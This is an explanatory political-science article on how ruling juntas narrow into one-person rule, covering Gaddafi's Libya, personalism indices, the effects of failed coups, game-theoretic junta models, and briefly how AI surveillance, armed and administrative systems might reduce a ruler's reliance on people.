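# From junta to one-person rule: how power narrows after a seizure, and whether AI speeds it up

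## What does it mean for power to become personal?

Dictators seldom take power alone. A group of officers, a party or a rebel army seizes the state, and its leading members divide government posts among themselves. In some of these regimes, one member then gains power at the expense of the others, until no colleague can overrule or remove that member. Political scientists call this process personalization, and Libya in the 1970s is a clear case.

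On 1 September 1969 a group of young army officers overthrew King Idris of Libya, and twelve of them formed a Revolutionary Command Council with Muammar Gaddafi as chairman. A constitutional proclamation that December made the council the supreme executive and legislative authority. According to Country Studies' *The Revolutionary Command Council (RCC)*, part of a handbook series from the US Library of Congress, the members debated each issue until they had enough agreement for a common position. Gaddafi dominated but could not simply impose his will. He let a fellow member, Abdel Salam Jallud, become prime minister in 1972 and take over his other administrative duties in 1974, but Gaddafi stayed commander-in-chief. In 1975 a faction of the council joined several army officers in a failed coup attempt. After the purge that followed, only five of the twelve members remained. One had died in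 a car accident, two had resigned earlier, and four lost their seats in 1975. In March 1977 a new General People's Congress replaced the council, and Country Studies records that the five survivors moved into its secretariat, with Gaddafi as secretary general. Two years later he resigned from all his formal posts but continued to rule the country until 2011.

### The seizure, and the struggle after it

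The Libyan officers and the soldiers behind them were a seizure group, which *How Dictatorships Work* (Geddes, Wright and Frantz) defines as the small group that ousts the old government, together with that group's organized base of support. In a coup, that base may be part or all of the army. Gaddafi's council was a junta, a small committee, usually of officers, that rules collectively after the seizure.

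The ruling coalition is a broader category than the seizure group, and its membership changes. In *The Politics of Authoritarian Rule*, Svolik defines it as the people who support a dictator and, together with the dictator, hold enough power to guarantee the regime's survival. In the first weeks nearly all of them come from the seizure group, but later members can come from elsewhere. After 1975, for example, Gaddafi brought men from his own tribe, and eventually from his family, into sensitive army and security posts.

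Insiders can remove a leader through a coup, an illegal attempt by people within the regime, usually soldiers, to oust the ruler. Geddes, Wright and Frantz count only overthrows by members of the regime's military as coups, while Svolik counts forced removal by any insider, which affects comparisons of their figures. A leader can remove insiders through a purge, which may mean dismissal, exile, prison or death.

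Personalism is the degree to which a leader personally controls appointments, the party and the security forces at a given moment. Personalization is the process by which that control increases. A regime can therefore be highly personalist without personalizing any further, because the leader gained that control long ago.

Seizing power and concentrating it in one person are separate events, sometimes years apart. Geddes (1999) observed in *What Do We Know About Democratization After Twenty Years?* that one-person regimes generally develop after the seizure, out of a struggle among the winners. In most military regimes and some party regimes, outsiders can see the factions fighting within a few months of the seizure. This is partly because plotters plan the coup in more detail than the government that follows it. The officers who seized power in Mauritania in 2008, for example, had not properly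 worked out who would sit on their ruling council. In some groups that seize power, more than one member expects to become the leader.

Other plotters foresee the danger and try to prevent it. Before the 1976 coup in Argentina, the factions of the armed forces spent months negotiating how to share power, and the resulting arrangements were so cumbersome that at times they nearly paralysed the government. Plotters also look for a safe chairman. Chile's officers chose Augusto Pinochet to lead because he was the most senior member of the junta and seemed professional, respectful of rules and rather dull, but they misjudged him badly. Brazil's officers had picked Humberto Castello Branco in 1964 for much the same qualities, and he did resist building up personal power. A reputation for modesty before a coup is evidently a poor guide to conduct after it, and Geddes adds that agreements made beforehand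 are often unenforceable. In Libya too, Country Studies notes, Gaddafi and his associates insisted at first that their government would not rest on individual leadership.

### Why the leader and the allies want different things

Members of a dictator's inner circle all want the regime to survive, since most would lose office if it fell and some would lose much more, but they also compete with each other. Geddes, Wright and Frantz (2018) argue in *Power Concentration*, a chapter of the same book, that the dictator's part in this competition is to take power and resources for himself to make his position safer.

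Dictators have reason to fear the people around them. Svolik examined leaders of dictatorships who lost power between 1946 and 2008 by some route other than natural death or a constitutional procedure such as an election or hereditary succession. He could establish how 303 of them fell. Regime insiders removed 205, more than two-thirds. Popular uprisings removed 32, another 30 stepped down under public pressure to democratize, assassins killed 20, and foreign intervention removed 16. The ranking is the same when leaders who lasted less than a year are excluded. Because the count omits dictators who died naturally or left office by constitutional means, it does not give the odds that a given dictator will face a coup.

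The people a new leader most needs are also the best placed to end the leader's rule. A general whose troops guard the capital, for example, can use them to overthrow the leader. Escribà-Folch and Timoneda's *Personalism in Dictatorships* describes how dictators respond by trying to depend less on the groups that helped them seize power, which weakens those groups' ability to replace them.

The allies keep their posts, their income and their say in policy only as long as the leader would suffer for taking them away. If the leader breaks a promise, they cannot appeal to an independent court, because a dictatorship has no outside authority that could enforce a bargain between its most powerful members, and each side knows that violence may settle a dispute. The allies can only threaten to remove the leader, so they try to keep the leader dependent on them. For example, *Military Rule* (Geddes,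 Frantz and Wright, 2014) reports that when officers rule as a group, they often insist that the general who becomes dictator retire from active duty, so that he loses control over their careers.

Old friendship does not remove the conflict. Omar Muhayshi had been Gaddafi's constant companion since their school days, and he was public prosecutor when the new regime tried senior figures of the old one. UNHCR, the United Nations refugee agency, quotes John Cooley's book *Libyan Sandstorm* (1987) on the friction that later arose inside the council. Muhayshi was one of the four members who left it in 1975.

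Fellow officers' threat to remove a dictator works only if he believes it. Geddes, Wright and Frantz point out that he must also believe their promise to support him if he consults them, because otherwise he has no reason to do so. Officers in a divided or undisciplined army cannot make that promise believable, because junior officers may mount a coup without them. Researchers use formal models of this bargaining to try to explain when the threat works and when it stops working.

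Svolik calls a regime a contested autocracy if allies can still check the leader by threatening rebellion, and an established autocracy if the leader has grown too strong for any such threat. He finds the same contrast in Machiavelli, who wrote that the king of France could not strip his barons of their privileges without endangering himself, while the Turkish sultan's ministers were his slaves. Allies rarely overthrow an established autocrat. Stalin died of a stroke, a foreign invasion brought down Saddam Hussein, and a popular uprising ended Gaddafi's rule.

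A leader moves from one position to the other mainly by three means:

- Purges take out the allies who could organize resistance, and warn those who stay.
- Control of appointments fills the vacancies with people who owe their careers to the leader; Pinochet, who remained on active duty, controlled promotions and retirements in the Chilean army for sixteen years.
- Personal control of the security forces lets the leader threaten and coerce colleagues who could once have done the same to him.

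### A type of regime, or a matter of degree?

All three can operate in any kind of dictatorship. A military regime may be run by a junta, whose members limit the dictator's discretion, or by a strongman who answers to no other officer. Ruling parties also vary in how much they restrain their leaders. Zambia's had led the independence movement and had a real network in the country, but until 1967 its leader, Kenneth Kaunda, chose the members of its executive committee himself. People who owe their seats to the leader are poorly placed to restrain him. Royal families can restrain a king when his brothers, uncles and sons run the important ministries and command the army. In an extreme case, they can dismiss him. Oman's ruling family did so in 1970, when Qabus bin Said ousted his father at the family's behest and with British support.

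Geddes's 1999 article instead treated personal rule as a separate type of regime. It sorted 163 authoritarian regimes into personalist, military and single-party types, with mixed categories for those that didn't fit just one. A regime counted as personalist if access to office and its rewards depended mostly on one leader's discretion. The leader might be an officer or might have founded a party, but neither the army nor the party could make decisions independently of the leader's whims. Rafael Trujillo's Dominican Republic and Idi Amin's Uganda clearly met this definition. Geddes put Pinochet's Chile and Suharto's Indonesia in mixed categories because the military kept some influence of its own.

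She designed the scheme to explain why dictatorships end in such different ways, and the types did differ. Military regimes tended to break up from within, while personalist ones were especially vulnerable to the leader's death and to violent overthrow. If a regime changed character over time, she labeled it by its later and usually more stable period. That is sensible in a study of how regimes end, but it leaves out the years in which a junta turned into the rule of one man.

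Svolik objected that the categories overlap and do not cover every case. Military rule, single-party rule and the concentration of power in one person are separate dimensions, and a regime can score high on several at once. A researcher who has to choose one label must weigh these dimensions against each other without a common scale, and will struggle to say in which year a military dictatorship became a personalist one.

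The critics have largely won this point, and Geddes was among those who changed the approach. Her later work with Wright and Frantz treats personalism as a trait that every dictatorship has to some extent and that can rise or fall during one leader's tenure. They built a yearly index of it from observable acts such as purging officers. In *The latent characteristics that structure autocratic rule*, Wright estimates personalism, party dominance and military rule as three dimensions that each vary over time. Kuehn, Llanos and Richter (2026) extend the argument to all types of regime, warning that fixed labels hide the gradual concentration of authority in individual executives. The types remain useful for comparing, say, juntas with strongmen, but a scale is better for tracking a regime's shift from one to the other, since Libya would have the same fixed label in 1970 and 1980.

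However, it is hard to judge from outside how personal a leader's power has become. Many people in the early 1970s thought the Libyan council was Gaddafi's rubber stamp. Country Studies calls that impression inaccurate and reports that observers attributed the members' loyalty to real agreement with him. Colleagues who agree with a leader vote the same way as those who are afraid to disagree, and the difference may not be visible until they quarrel with him.

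### Where AI comes in

Every method leaders use to concentrate power requires many people. To purge the right rivals, a leader needs informers and police to find out what insiders are planning. Soldiers and guards must be willing to make the arrests and, if necessary, fight other soldiers. Officials have to carry out orders, collect taxes and pay the troops. All these people can leak, stall, refuse or change sides, and the leader's allies often command them. This is a large part of why the allies are dangerous, and therefore why the leader bargains with them.

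Three kinds of AI system could change this. Surveillance systems search messages, calls, movements and payments for signs of disloyalty, and the relevant ones here monitor generals and ministers rather than crowds. Armed systems, such as drones and robots, can guard a building or attack a target with less human direction. Administrative systems do the work of officials, such as drafting orders, processing claims, keeping accounts and checking whether subordinates have followed instructions.

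Versions of all three exist in 2026 as tools within human organizations, but no government runs a secret police, an army or a civil service without people. Police forces use face recognition and software that searches intercepted communications, but analysts and officers decide whom to suspect and make the arrests. Some drones can follow a target without a pilot's guidance, but people plan their missions, arm them and repair them. AI agents write software and do a good deal of office work in companies and in ministries, where officials can still decline to act on the results.

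No AI system in service can fully replace the people a ruler depends on. Such a system would have to find plotters, defeat mutinous troops or keep a state running with nobody in a position to refuse. Historical data cannot directly test claims about how it would affect dictators, because Svolik's figures stop in 2008 and every ruler in them depended on human soldiers and officials. Between the tools of 2026 and full replacement is a long intermediate stage in which a ruler still needs people, but fewer of them and perhaps different ones, such as the technicians who hold the access codes.

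## How is one-person rule measured, and how fast does it grow?

Nobody can observe a dictator's power directly, so researchers record what the dictator has done and infer the power from that. Geddes and colleagues built an index this way, and Wright developed it further. The index covers dictatorships from 1946 to 2010, and for each year coders answered eight questions about the leader.

| Party and offices | Security forces |
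|---|---|
| Does access to high office depend on loyalty to the leader? | Does the leader personally control the security apparatus? |
| Did the leader create a new support party after taking power? | Does the leader promote loyal officers, or force officers from other groups to retire? |
| Does the leader choose the members of the party's executive committee? | Has the leader created a paramilitary unit, presidential guard or new security force loyal to him? |
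| Is that committee absent, or a rubber stamp? | Does the leader imprison or kill officers from other groups without a fair trial? |

Seven of the questions are yes-or-no, and the one about promoting officers has three possible answers. The question about the security apparatus goes back to Karen Remmer's 1989 work on Latin American dictatorships led by officers. As Geddes and colleagues summarize it, the security services under a junta usually stay in the ordinary military chain of command. A secret police that reports to only one general is therefore a sign that the other generals have lost power.

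### From eight answers to one score

Simply counting the yeses would treat all eight answers as equally good evidence, which they probably are not. Wright used item response theory instead, a method best known from the grading of exams whose questions differ in quality. In its common two-parameter form, the chance of a yes on a given question is

P(yes) = 1 / (1 + e^−(αθ − β))

Here θ is the leader's unobserved level of personalism in that year. β is the question's difficulty, and a higher β makes a yes less likely at any given level of personalism. α is the question's discrimination, or how sharply its answer separates more personalist leaders from less personalist ones. For an invented question with β = 0 and α = 2, the chance of a yes rises from 50% at θ = 0 to 88% at θ = 1. For another with the same β but α = 0.5, it rises only to 62%, so a yes is weak evidence of personalism.

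A computer estimates all three quantities together from the answers for every leader and year. A question gets a high α and counts for more if leaders with a "yes" on it also tend to have a "yes" on other questions. The finished score runs from 0 to 1.

A leader can score 0 and still have personal power. Escribà-Folch and Timoneda report that Lee Kuan Yew, who governed Singapore from independence in 1965 until 1990, scored 0 throughout, the lowest level in the sample, though few people would call him powerless. The scale also has no natural units, a weakness that Blattman, Gehlbach and Yu (2025), in *The Personalist Penalty*, find in most measures of this kind. A move from 0.2 to 0.4 therefore doesn't mean that a leader's power doubled, and the percentage changes that researchers often quote make the same increase look larger for leaders who started low.

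A single score also doesn't show how a leader reached it. The eight answers are only loosely correlated (0.10 to 0.49 for any pair), so one leader can reach a given score mainly through the party and another mainly through the army.

### Rival measures

*An index of personal power*, a software guide, sorts earlier, cruder measures of one-person rule into three types: constraints on the executive, the share of a regime's duration that one leader has held power, and overall judgements of whether a regime is personal. The guide's own index combines all three.

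Escribà-Folch and Timoneda object to measuring one-person rule by executive constraints or by length of tenure. Scores for executive constraints, such as Polity IV's, measure only institutional limits and vary little among dictatorships. The problem with tenure is worse, because leaders may last as a result of concentrating power. A researcher who measures power by tenure can't then test whether concentrating power helps leaders last. Jessica Weeks (2014) calculated the proportion of yes answers to the questions behind Geddes's old typology, but that figure also changes little while one leader is in office.

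Sumner and Gandhi (2020), in *Measuring the Consolidation of Power in Nondemocracies*, also use item response theory, but with different indicators. They count purges of civilians as well as officers, cabinet changes, relatives in power and the number of official posts the leader holds. They do not measure whether the leader personally controls the security apparatus. The choice of indicators can change how a regime is rated. For Robert Mugabe's Zimbabwe, their index shows a weak army and a weak ruling party, while the Geddes index shows both as fairly strong. The army and the party removed Mugabe in 2017, which fits the Geddes index better.

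Kaire (2022), in *Can't coalesce, can't constrain*, objects that both indexes give an indicator the same meaning everywhere, as if a ruling party restrained a leader equally well with or without a powerful army beside it. His model lets α and β differ from regime to regime. In a simulation, the standard model's error in recovering the hidden score was 20% larger than that of his model. However, he generated the data with indicators whose meaning varied, which favours his model.

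His other objection is more interesting. Insiders may hold plenty of posts and still fail to restrain a leader because they cannot agree among themselves. Kaire therefore measures their capacity to act together:

collective action = power-sharing + (cohesion × power-sharing)

Both parts run from 0 to 1. Insiders with no share of power score 0 however united they are. Insiders with a full share score 1 if they are completely divided and 2 if they are fully united.

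In Mexico, reforms in 1977 and 1983 let genuine opposition parties into the political system and gave more power to local authorities, and the ruling coalition became a mixture of rival interests. Miguel de la Madrid, president in the 1980s, later recalled that his power grew as the old guard realized he had alternatives to them. The Geddes index hardly changes in this period, and Sumner and Gandhi's index suggests that insiders had never been stronger, but Kaire's measure shows a slow decline in their influence from 1977. A leader can evidently gain power relative to his colleagues without taking any of the eight steps on the Geddes list.

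Kaire also leaves purges out on purpose. Some dictators purge when their colleagues are too weak to resist and others when their colleagues have become dangerously strong, so a purge alone does not show who is stronger. This is a fair criticism of the other two indices. His measure predicts human rights abuses better than they do, but it measures something slightly different, which is how well insiders could resist rather than how much power the leader has taken. The Geddes index is more useful for dating a leader's gains because it records specific acts and the years they happened.

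### Which moves come first?

Because the index records those acts separately, Escribà-Folch and Timoneda could trace the order in which 466 dictators carried them out. On the civilian side, 166 leaders started by filling high offices with loyal people, 83% of them in their first year. Only 43 started with one of the other three civilian acts. The pattern was similar in the armed forces.

| First move in the armed forces | Leaders | Made it in year one | Average years in power |
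|---|---|---|---|
| Promoting loyal officers | 139 | 84% | 9.3 |
| Promoting loyal officers and taking control of the security apparatus | 46 | 91% | 12.5 |
| Promoting loyal officers and purging others | 43 | 95% | 8.9 |
| Taking control of the security apparatus | 42 | 81% | 11.5 |
| Creating a paramilitary force | 10 | 70% | 12.5 |
| Purging officers | 7 | 100% | 3.7 |

The seven leaders who began with purges alone did badly. Twenty-nine others purged as a second step. On average, they did so nearly six years after the first step and lasted 16 years in power. Eight of those 29 had started by both promoting loyal officers and taking control of the security apparatus, and they averaged 22.6 years. Escribà-Folch and Timoneda conclude that purges have been more effective as a second move, because loyal appointments provoke less backlash.

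These averages do not show that, though it may be true. A leader has to be in office to make a second move, and half of all the dictators in the sample were gone within about five years. Leaders who fell early could easily be in the group that purged at once, but most had no chance to be in the group that purged later. Epidemiologists call this immortal time bias. If patients must survive a year before they can receive a drug, those who receive it will outlive the others even if it does nothing. A fairer test would compare leaders who purged in, say, their seventh year with leaders who reached that year but did not purge in it. The early purgers may also have been weak to begin with, and Escribà-Folch and Timoneda themselves call them "probably desperate".

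The same problem affects the 93 leaders, a fifth of the sample, who took none of the eight steps. Leonid Brezhnev led the Soviet Union for 18 years and Sangoulé Lamizana ruled what is now Burkina Faso for 14, but the other 91 lasted only 2.7 years on average. Many of these probably fell before they had time to do much, or were too weak to try. Escribà-Folch and Timoneda leave open whether inaction shortened their rule, though Brezhnev and Lamizana show that a dictator can survive for a long time without taking any of the steps.

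Yearly coding also cannot show which of two moves in the same year came first, which may be why so many leaders seem to make their first moves in pairs. Some individual cases look doubtful too. Escribà-Folch and Timoneda cite Deng Xiaoping as a leader who promoted loyal officers and purged later, but they describe him as appointing people on merit, and the 1989 purge they cite targeted reformers in the Chinese Communist Party, not officers.

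The average score across all leaders rises quickly in the first years and levels off after about 20 years. Leaders who stay in office that long are not representative, so the curve does not describe a typical career. Some leaders move much faster than the average. Moussa Dadis Camara, who seized power in Guinea in December 2008, made all four military moves during 2009. He lost power in January 2010, and moving so fast may have contributed to his fall.

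### What a failed coup does

Between these bursts, growth is usually slow. Timoneda, Escribà-Folch and Chin argue in *The Rush to Personalize* and its online appendix that many of the bursts follow failed coups. For a while after a failed coup, the leader has little reason to take the threat of another seriously. The attempt has also exposed the leader's enemies. Colleagues who stayed out of it have learned that a rival faction might have taken their places, so they are more willing to accept measures that protect the leader, even if they lose some influence themselves.

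The three researchers combined the personalism index with two existing lists of coups. One list gives 139 failed coups in their data and the other gives 176. In their main comparison, they set each leader's scores in the three years after a failed coup against his own scores in the three years before it, adjusting for national income, economic growth, oil income and military spending.

In a year without a coup attempt, a dictator's score rose by 0.009 on average. When a leader survived an attempt, it rose by 0.06. In the main model, the predicted score rose from 0.366 at the time of the failed coup to 0.497 two years later, a gain that would take more than 14 years at the ordinary pace. Scores had fallen slightly, on average, over the three years before the failed coup, so the rise did not continue an earlier trend.

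The researchers also tried to rule out other explanations. Dictators' scores fell sharply after failed assassination attempts and then recovered slowly, rather than jumping as they should if dictators merely use any attack as a pretext. Scores also dipped slightly after the start of a civil war. Unlike after a coup, leaders usually learn little from either event about which insiders are disloyal.

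Their most demanding test was a synthetic control, which builds an artificial comparison case from a weighted mix of real ones. They took 23 leaders who had survived a failed coup, with no successful coup in the three years before or after. They compared these leaders with 39 cases that had a successful coup but no failed one, weighted to match the survivors' earlier scores. Twelve months after the failed coup, the survivors' scores were 0.06 higher than the comparison group's.

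The comparison works if luck largely decides whether a coup succeeds, and in many cases it does. But a leader with a firm hold on the army may be more likely both to defeat a coup and to exploit the victory, which would make the effect of the failed coup look larger than it is. A coup can also be a response to a power grab already under way, as it partly was in Algeria in 1967. The country's leader, Houari Boumédiène, had stopped convening the ruling council that year because a rival faction outnumbered his own there, and in December he dismissed or reassigned five of its members. Days later the head of the rival faction, Colonel Tahar Zbiri, launched a coup that failed. The failure clearly helped Boumédiène. He then abolished the general staff and took personal command of the armed forces, and his score rose from 0.427 to 0.59.

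The long-run evidence is weaker. When the researchers used all the years in their data and allowed for scores tending to rise over time, the estimated effect shrank and was at best significant at the 10% level. It is reasonable to expect a jump within two years of a failed coup, but less clear how much of the leader's advantage remains a decade later. Leaders who never face a coup attempt may slowly catch up.

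Most of the early gain comes from the security forces rather than the party, and it remains when the researchers leave purges out of the calculation. Timoneda and colleagues call the promotion of loyal officers the strongest single effect. With the longer list of coups, the estimate is 0.235 for promotions and 0.160 for purges. However, promotions are coded from 0 to 2 and purges only from 0 to 1. If the calculation kept those scales, the effect on purges was larger relative to its range.

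The researchers spread yearly scores across months, so only case histories can show whether power shifts in weeks or over most of a year. In Sierra Leone, rebel officers nearly overthrew Siaka Stevens on 23 March 1971. The first of 200 to 300 troops from Guinea arrived within days to protect him, and eleven days after the attempt he proposed a new paramilitary force. By mid-April parliament had passed a republican constitution, which Stevens promptly had amended to make himself executive president. Politicians had been debating such a constitution for years, and the failed coup gave him his opportunity. His score rose from 0.251 to 0.585.

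### Libya and Russia

Iraq's score rose by half after a failed coup in 1973, and Libya's rose by 62% after one in 1975. Gaddafi purged the Revolutionary Command Council and sidelined the Arab Socialist Union, the official party since 1971. These were the two bodies whose members might have joined together to restrain him. The army also stopped recruiting by professional and technical criteria.

Even so, an air force unit based at Tobruk rebelled in August 1980, and Gaddafi needed the help of East German military advisers to crush the revolt. He then armed the "revolutionary committees" and built up several overlapping paramilitary forces, including a brigade under one of his sons. Another coup failed in October 1993. Members of the Warfalla, a tribe that had been allied with him, were implicated, and from then on he relied on a single force, the Jamahiriya Guard, to protect the regime. The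 largest shift in power came within about two years of the 1975 attempt, but Gaddafi kept adding to his defences for nearly two decades.

Vladimir Putin faced no coup attempt in the 2000s, and his score rose 12% over the decade, from 0.541 to 0.606. The contrast with Libya is real but easy to overstate, because Putin's score began the decade well above the average for dictators, which left it less room to climb, and because the index stops in 2010. Blattman and colleagues name him and Xi Jinping as rulers who have systematically removed institutional checks in recent years, and the index misses most of that.

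### The juntas of the 2020s

Kaire's measure ends in 2017, seven years after the Geddes index. Neither covers the officers who seized power in Mali in 2020 and 2021, Myanmar and Guinea in 2021, Burkina Faso twice in 2022, and Niger in 2023. They can be compared only roughly against the eight questions.

Several of these leaders have extended their time in office. A new charter in May 2024 gave Ibrahim Traoré of Burkina Faso another five years. Niger's Abdourahamane Tiani took office for a five-year term in March 2025. That July, Mali's unelected legislature gave Assimi Goïta a five-year term that can be renewed without an election. Mamady Doumbouya won Guinea's presidential election in December 2025, although he had promised not to stand. In Myanmar, Min Aung Hlaing dissolved the junta's ruling council in July 2025 and became chairman of the commission that replaced it.

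None of this would raise a leader's score by itself. None of the eight questions covers the length of a term, and a group of officers can extend its chairman's mandate while keeping him in check. How a leader treats fellow officers is better evidence. General Sadiba Koulibaly, once the second most powerful figure in Guinea's junta, died in custody in June 2024, days after a military court sentenced him to five years in prison. In August 2025 the Malian authorities arrested dozens of soldiers, including two generals, over an alleged coup plot. Either case might count as a purge, which would settle one of the eight questions, but that depends on whether a coder thought the officers belonged to a rival group and had a fair trial. Based on the failed-coup study, Goïta's score should rise sharply if the plot was real, but governments sometimes invent plots to justify arrests.

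## Why do some juntas stay collective while others shrink to one ruler?

Brazil's armed forces governed from 1964 to 1985 under five successive generals, none of whom kept the presidency for life. In Libya, one officer had broken the junta's power within about six years. Theorists try to explain such differences by working out what each member of a ruling group could gain by turning on the others and whether the others could stop him.

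The economist Gordon Tullock conjectured in *Autocracy* (1987) that juntas tend to end in the rule of one man, as Libya's did. One possible reason is that in a junta of three or more, a majority can expel the rest and share out their posts and income. The survivors then face the same temptation, until only two are left and the stronger gets rid of the weaker.

Daron Acemoglu, Georgy Egorov and Konstantin Sonin replied in two papers, *Coalition Formation in Non-Democracies* (2008) and *Do Juntas Lead to Personal Rule?* (2009). They accept that members of a junta cannot trust each other's promises, but argue that this distrust can also hold a junta together, because an officer invited to join a plot will worry that he could be removed next.

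### The next to go

In their model every member has a fixed amount of power, which all the others know. It might stand for troops, weapons or followers. A set of plotters can expel everyone else if

plotters' combined power > ½ × combined power of everyone still in the group

Expelled members get nothing and never return. The remaining members divide the spoils in proportion to their power. Nobody can make a binding promise to stop plotting.

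If three officers have powers of 3, 4 and 5, plotters need more than half the total of 12. No officer has that much power alone, but any two do together.

| Plotters | Combined power | What happens next |
|---|---|---|
| 3 and 4 | 7 | 4 expels 3 |
| 3 and 5 | 8 | 5 expels 3 |
| 4 and 5 | 9 | 5 expels 4 |

Any plot to remove one of the three officers needs both of the others, and the weaker of those two would be removed next. He therefore refuses to join, and all three stay. Acemoglu and colleagues call such a group self-enforcing, meaning that any subgroup strong enough to expel the rest would itself be unstable. The junta can stay collective even if the officers dislike each other and don't believe in sharing power.

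If a fourth officer with a power of 7.5 joins, the total rises to 19.5, and plotters need more than 9.75. The newcomer is the strongest of the four but can't win alone. The other three have 12 between them and already form a stable group, so they expel him.

The officer with a strength of 7.5 could try to save himself by offering an alliance. If only one officer joined him, he would expel that partner later. He could also expel officers 3 and 4 if both joined him, because his strength exceeds their combined 7. An alliance with officer 5 and one of the others would last, but his strength would give him so large a share of the spoils that officer 5 would receive only 30% to 32%, compared with 42% in the group without him.

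Short-sighted officers, who each seek the largest immediate share of the spoils and ignore what follows, behave differently. In the group of three, expelling officer 5 would raise officer 4's share from a third to 57% and officer 3's from 25% to 43%. So the two expel him, and then officer 4 expels officer 3. In the group of four, officer 3 gets the largest immediate share by joining the strongest man. The two expel the others, and a round later the strongest man, whom far-sighted colleagues would have removed, expels officer 3 and becomes sole ruler.

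Tullock's conjecture therefore holds in this model if the players look only one move ahead. If they look further, the outcome depends on how power is distributed, and a junta may stop shrinking before only one ruler is left.

When the members are nearly equal in power, the model also predicts the sizes at which a junta stops shrinking. A junta of two is unstable, but a junta of three is stable. Juntas of four, five or six are unstable because three members can expel the others and then stay together. (In a junta of six, the three strongest have slightly more than half the power.) A junta of seven lasts because plotters would need at least four people, and a group of four, five or six would go on to expel some of its own members. The next stable size is fifteen.

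These numbers are unreliable as forecasts. In theory, a council of twelve near-equals should shrink to seven and stay there. Libya's council of twelve shrank to five, but its members had never been close to equal. Acemoglu and colleagues apply their reasoning to the Soviet Politburo, but outsiders can only guess at each member's power there, as in Libya.

### What the officers would have to know

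Junta members, like outsiders, have to guess how strong each member is. Suppose two officers of similar strength are thinking of expelling a third. If both know which of them is weaker, the weaker one refuses, because the stronger could expel him next. If each believes he is the stronger, both may join the plot, and the one who is wrong will have made a fatal mistake. The stability of the group of three therefore depends on its members agreeing about who would win a fight between them.

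Junta members often act on poor information. Egorov and Sonin (2024) observe that dictators almost always end up in an informational vacuum, surrounded by loyal but incompetent subordinates. Ministries, committees and intelligence services that should collect and check information fail to do so. A general who relies on them may have little idea how many regiments would follow a rival.

The model also requires officers to have foresight, but those who have just seized power have little experience of dictatorship from the inside. Geddes and colleagues argue that this helps a regime's first leader, since the others can take some time to grasp the implications of his early appointments and decrees. The personalism index is consistent with this: first leaders' scores rise by nearly 0.15 in their first three years, and their successors' scores by less than half as much. When the researchers compare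 each leader only with his own earlier scores, the gains are almost 0.09 for first leaders and under 0.02 for later ones. Inexperience may not be the only reason, since a successor can inherit a secret police and a compliant party from the first leader, which leaves him fewer steps to take toward personal rule.

The model's least realistic assumption is that power stays fixed. In the group of three, officer 5 becomes sole ruler as soon as his power exceeds 7, the combined power of the other two. This is true whether the extra power comes from oil money, a foreign ally or control of an AI system. The group also collapses if officer 4 dies, because officer 5 can then expel officer 3.

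Becoming head of state brings a large gain in power. The new leader has the most direct access to state revenue and the reports of the security services, as well as influence over appointments. Geddes and colleagues give several examples of plotters who handed this power to someone they thought harmless. Hastings Banda was a doctor who had worked outside Malawi for more than twenty years when young nationalists recruited him as their candidate, assuming he had no long-term ambitions. After the election he dismissed them from the cabinet, drove them into exile and ruled for more than thirty years. In Benin, junior officers invited Major Mathieu Kérékou to lead their 1972 coup. Within three years he had excluded the original plotters from the government and jailed several of them.

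The plotters in both countries had started out stronger than the leaders they chose. Explaining how they lost that advantage requires a theory in which the balance of power can change after the seizure.

### Taking power a little at a time

*Power sharing and leadership dynamics in authoritarian regimes* (Svolik 2009) models a repeated contest between a leader and the ruling coalition. The leader can respect the existing division of power or try to take more, perhaps by putting a cousin in command of a garrison. His allies in the coalition can't see directly what he is doing. They see only signs, such as an odd promotion or missing money, which may have an innocent explanation.

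The allies then choose whether to attempt a coup. If it fails, the leader can imprison or kill those who took part. If they hold back and he has taken more power, their next coup is less likely to succeed. The leader also takes a risk, since each attempt to gain power may provoke a coup that removes him. Geddes and colleagues find that 20% of dictators are jailed or killed within a year of losing office and that another fifth flee abroad.

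A much simplified version with invented numbers shows how the allies can lose control. Say their full share of power is worth 10 to them, the share left after a successful power grab is worth 2, and a failed coup costs them 10. A successful coup restores the full share. If p is the chance of success, and the allies are sure that the leader has cheated them, a coup is worth attempting when

10p − 10(1 − p) > 2

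which means that p must be above 0.6. But if the allies think there is an even chance that he has done nothing, waiting is worth 6 to them on average, the midpoint between 10 and 2. A coup is now worthwhile only if p is above 0.8.

Suppose p, the chance that a coup succeeds, starts at 0.75 and falls by 0.1 with each power grab. After the leader's first grab, the allies see ambiguous signs and wait. The chance is now 0.65, so they would still act if they had proof. A second grab lowers it to 0.55. Even with proof, a coup is now a worse bet for the allies than accepting the power they have left, so the leader can take the rest openly.

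The allies could act earlier, on weaker evidence, but they would then sometimes risk their lives to overthrow a leader who had kept to the bargain. They have to accept some mistaken coups to deter cheating, because a leader could safely cheat every time if they never acted on doubtful evidence.

This threshold separates Svolik's contested autocrats, whose allies can still threaten them, from his established ones. Two leaders can begin with equal power and similar ambitions, and one may fall in his second year because his allies happened to read the signs correctly, while the other dies in office decades later. This helps explain why dictators' time in office varies so widely.

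Many dictators never become secure in power. Regime insiders were behind most of the non-constitutional exits that Svolik could classify. Gehlbach, Sonin and Svolik (2016) cite his figures for all leadership changes in dictatorships between 1946 and 2008. About two-thirds of these changes broke official rules or established conventions, almost half involved the military, and about a third involved overt violence. But Geddes and colleagues attribute only about a quarter of the leadership changes that the regime survived to coups, and most of the others to deaths, party decisions and term limits that insiders enforced.

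These figures show that insiders are dangerous to leaders, but not that leaders escape them in the way Svolik describes, because nobody records secret power grabs. The personalism index allows a more direct test of his theory, which implies that early gains in power should lead to later ones. Leaders whose scores rose a lot in their first three years gained more than 0.06 further between their fourth and tenth years, and leaders without that early rise did not catch up. First leaders with early scores in the top third of the index stayed in power for 14.7 years on average, compared with 7.8 years for those in the bottom third.

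The difference in survival is weaker evidence than it looks, because a general who already commands the best troops can take over the security police early and expect a long career even if the takeover adds nothing to his safety. The continued rise in scores is more convincing because the researchers compared each leader with himself, though they could only follow leaders who were still in office.

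Secrecy explains some power grabs better than others. A leader's allies may not notice when he quietly moves money from the army to his own guard, but they know when he bans a party or arrests a minister. If they see such a move and still don't respond, uncertainty about his intentions can't be the main reason. Regular meetings of a council or politburo can reduce that uncertainty, but Boix and Svolik (2009) argue that these bodies restrain a leader only while his allies can credibly threaten to revolt.

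An established autocrat's dominance may also be temporary, because failure or age can make the threat of removal by his allies credible again. Mao Zedong lost power to his colleagues after his industrialization campaign, the Great Leap Forward, ended in disaster. During the Cultural Revolution, he took back more than he had lost. Paraguay's Alfredo Stroessner dominated his regime for decades, but as he aged, members of his inner circle began fighting over the succession, and one of them overthrew him.

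### One faction at a time

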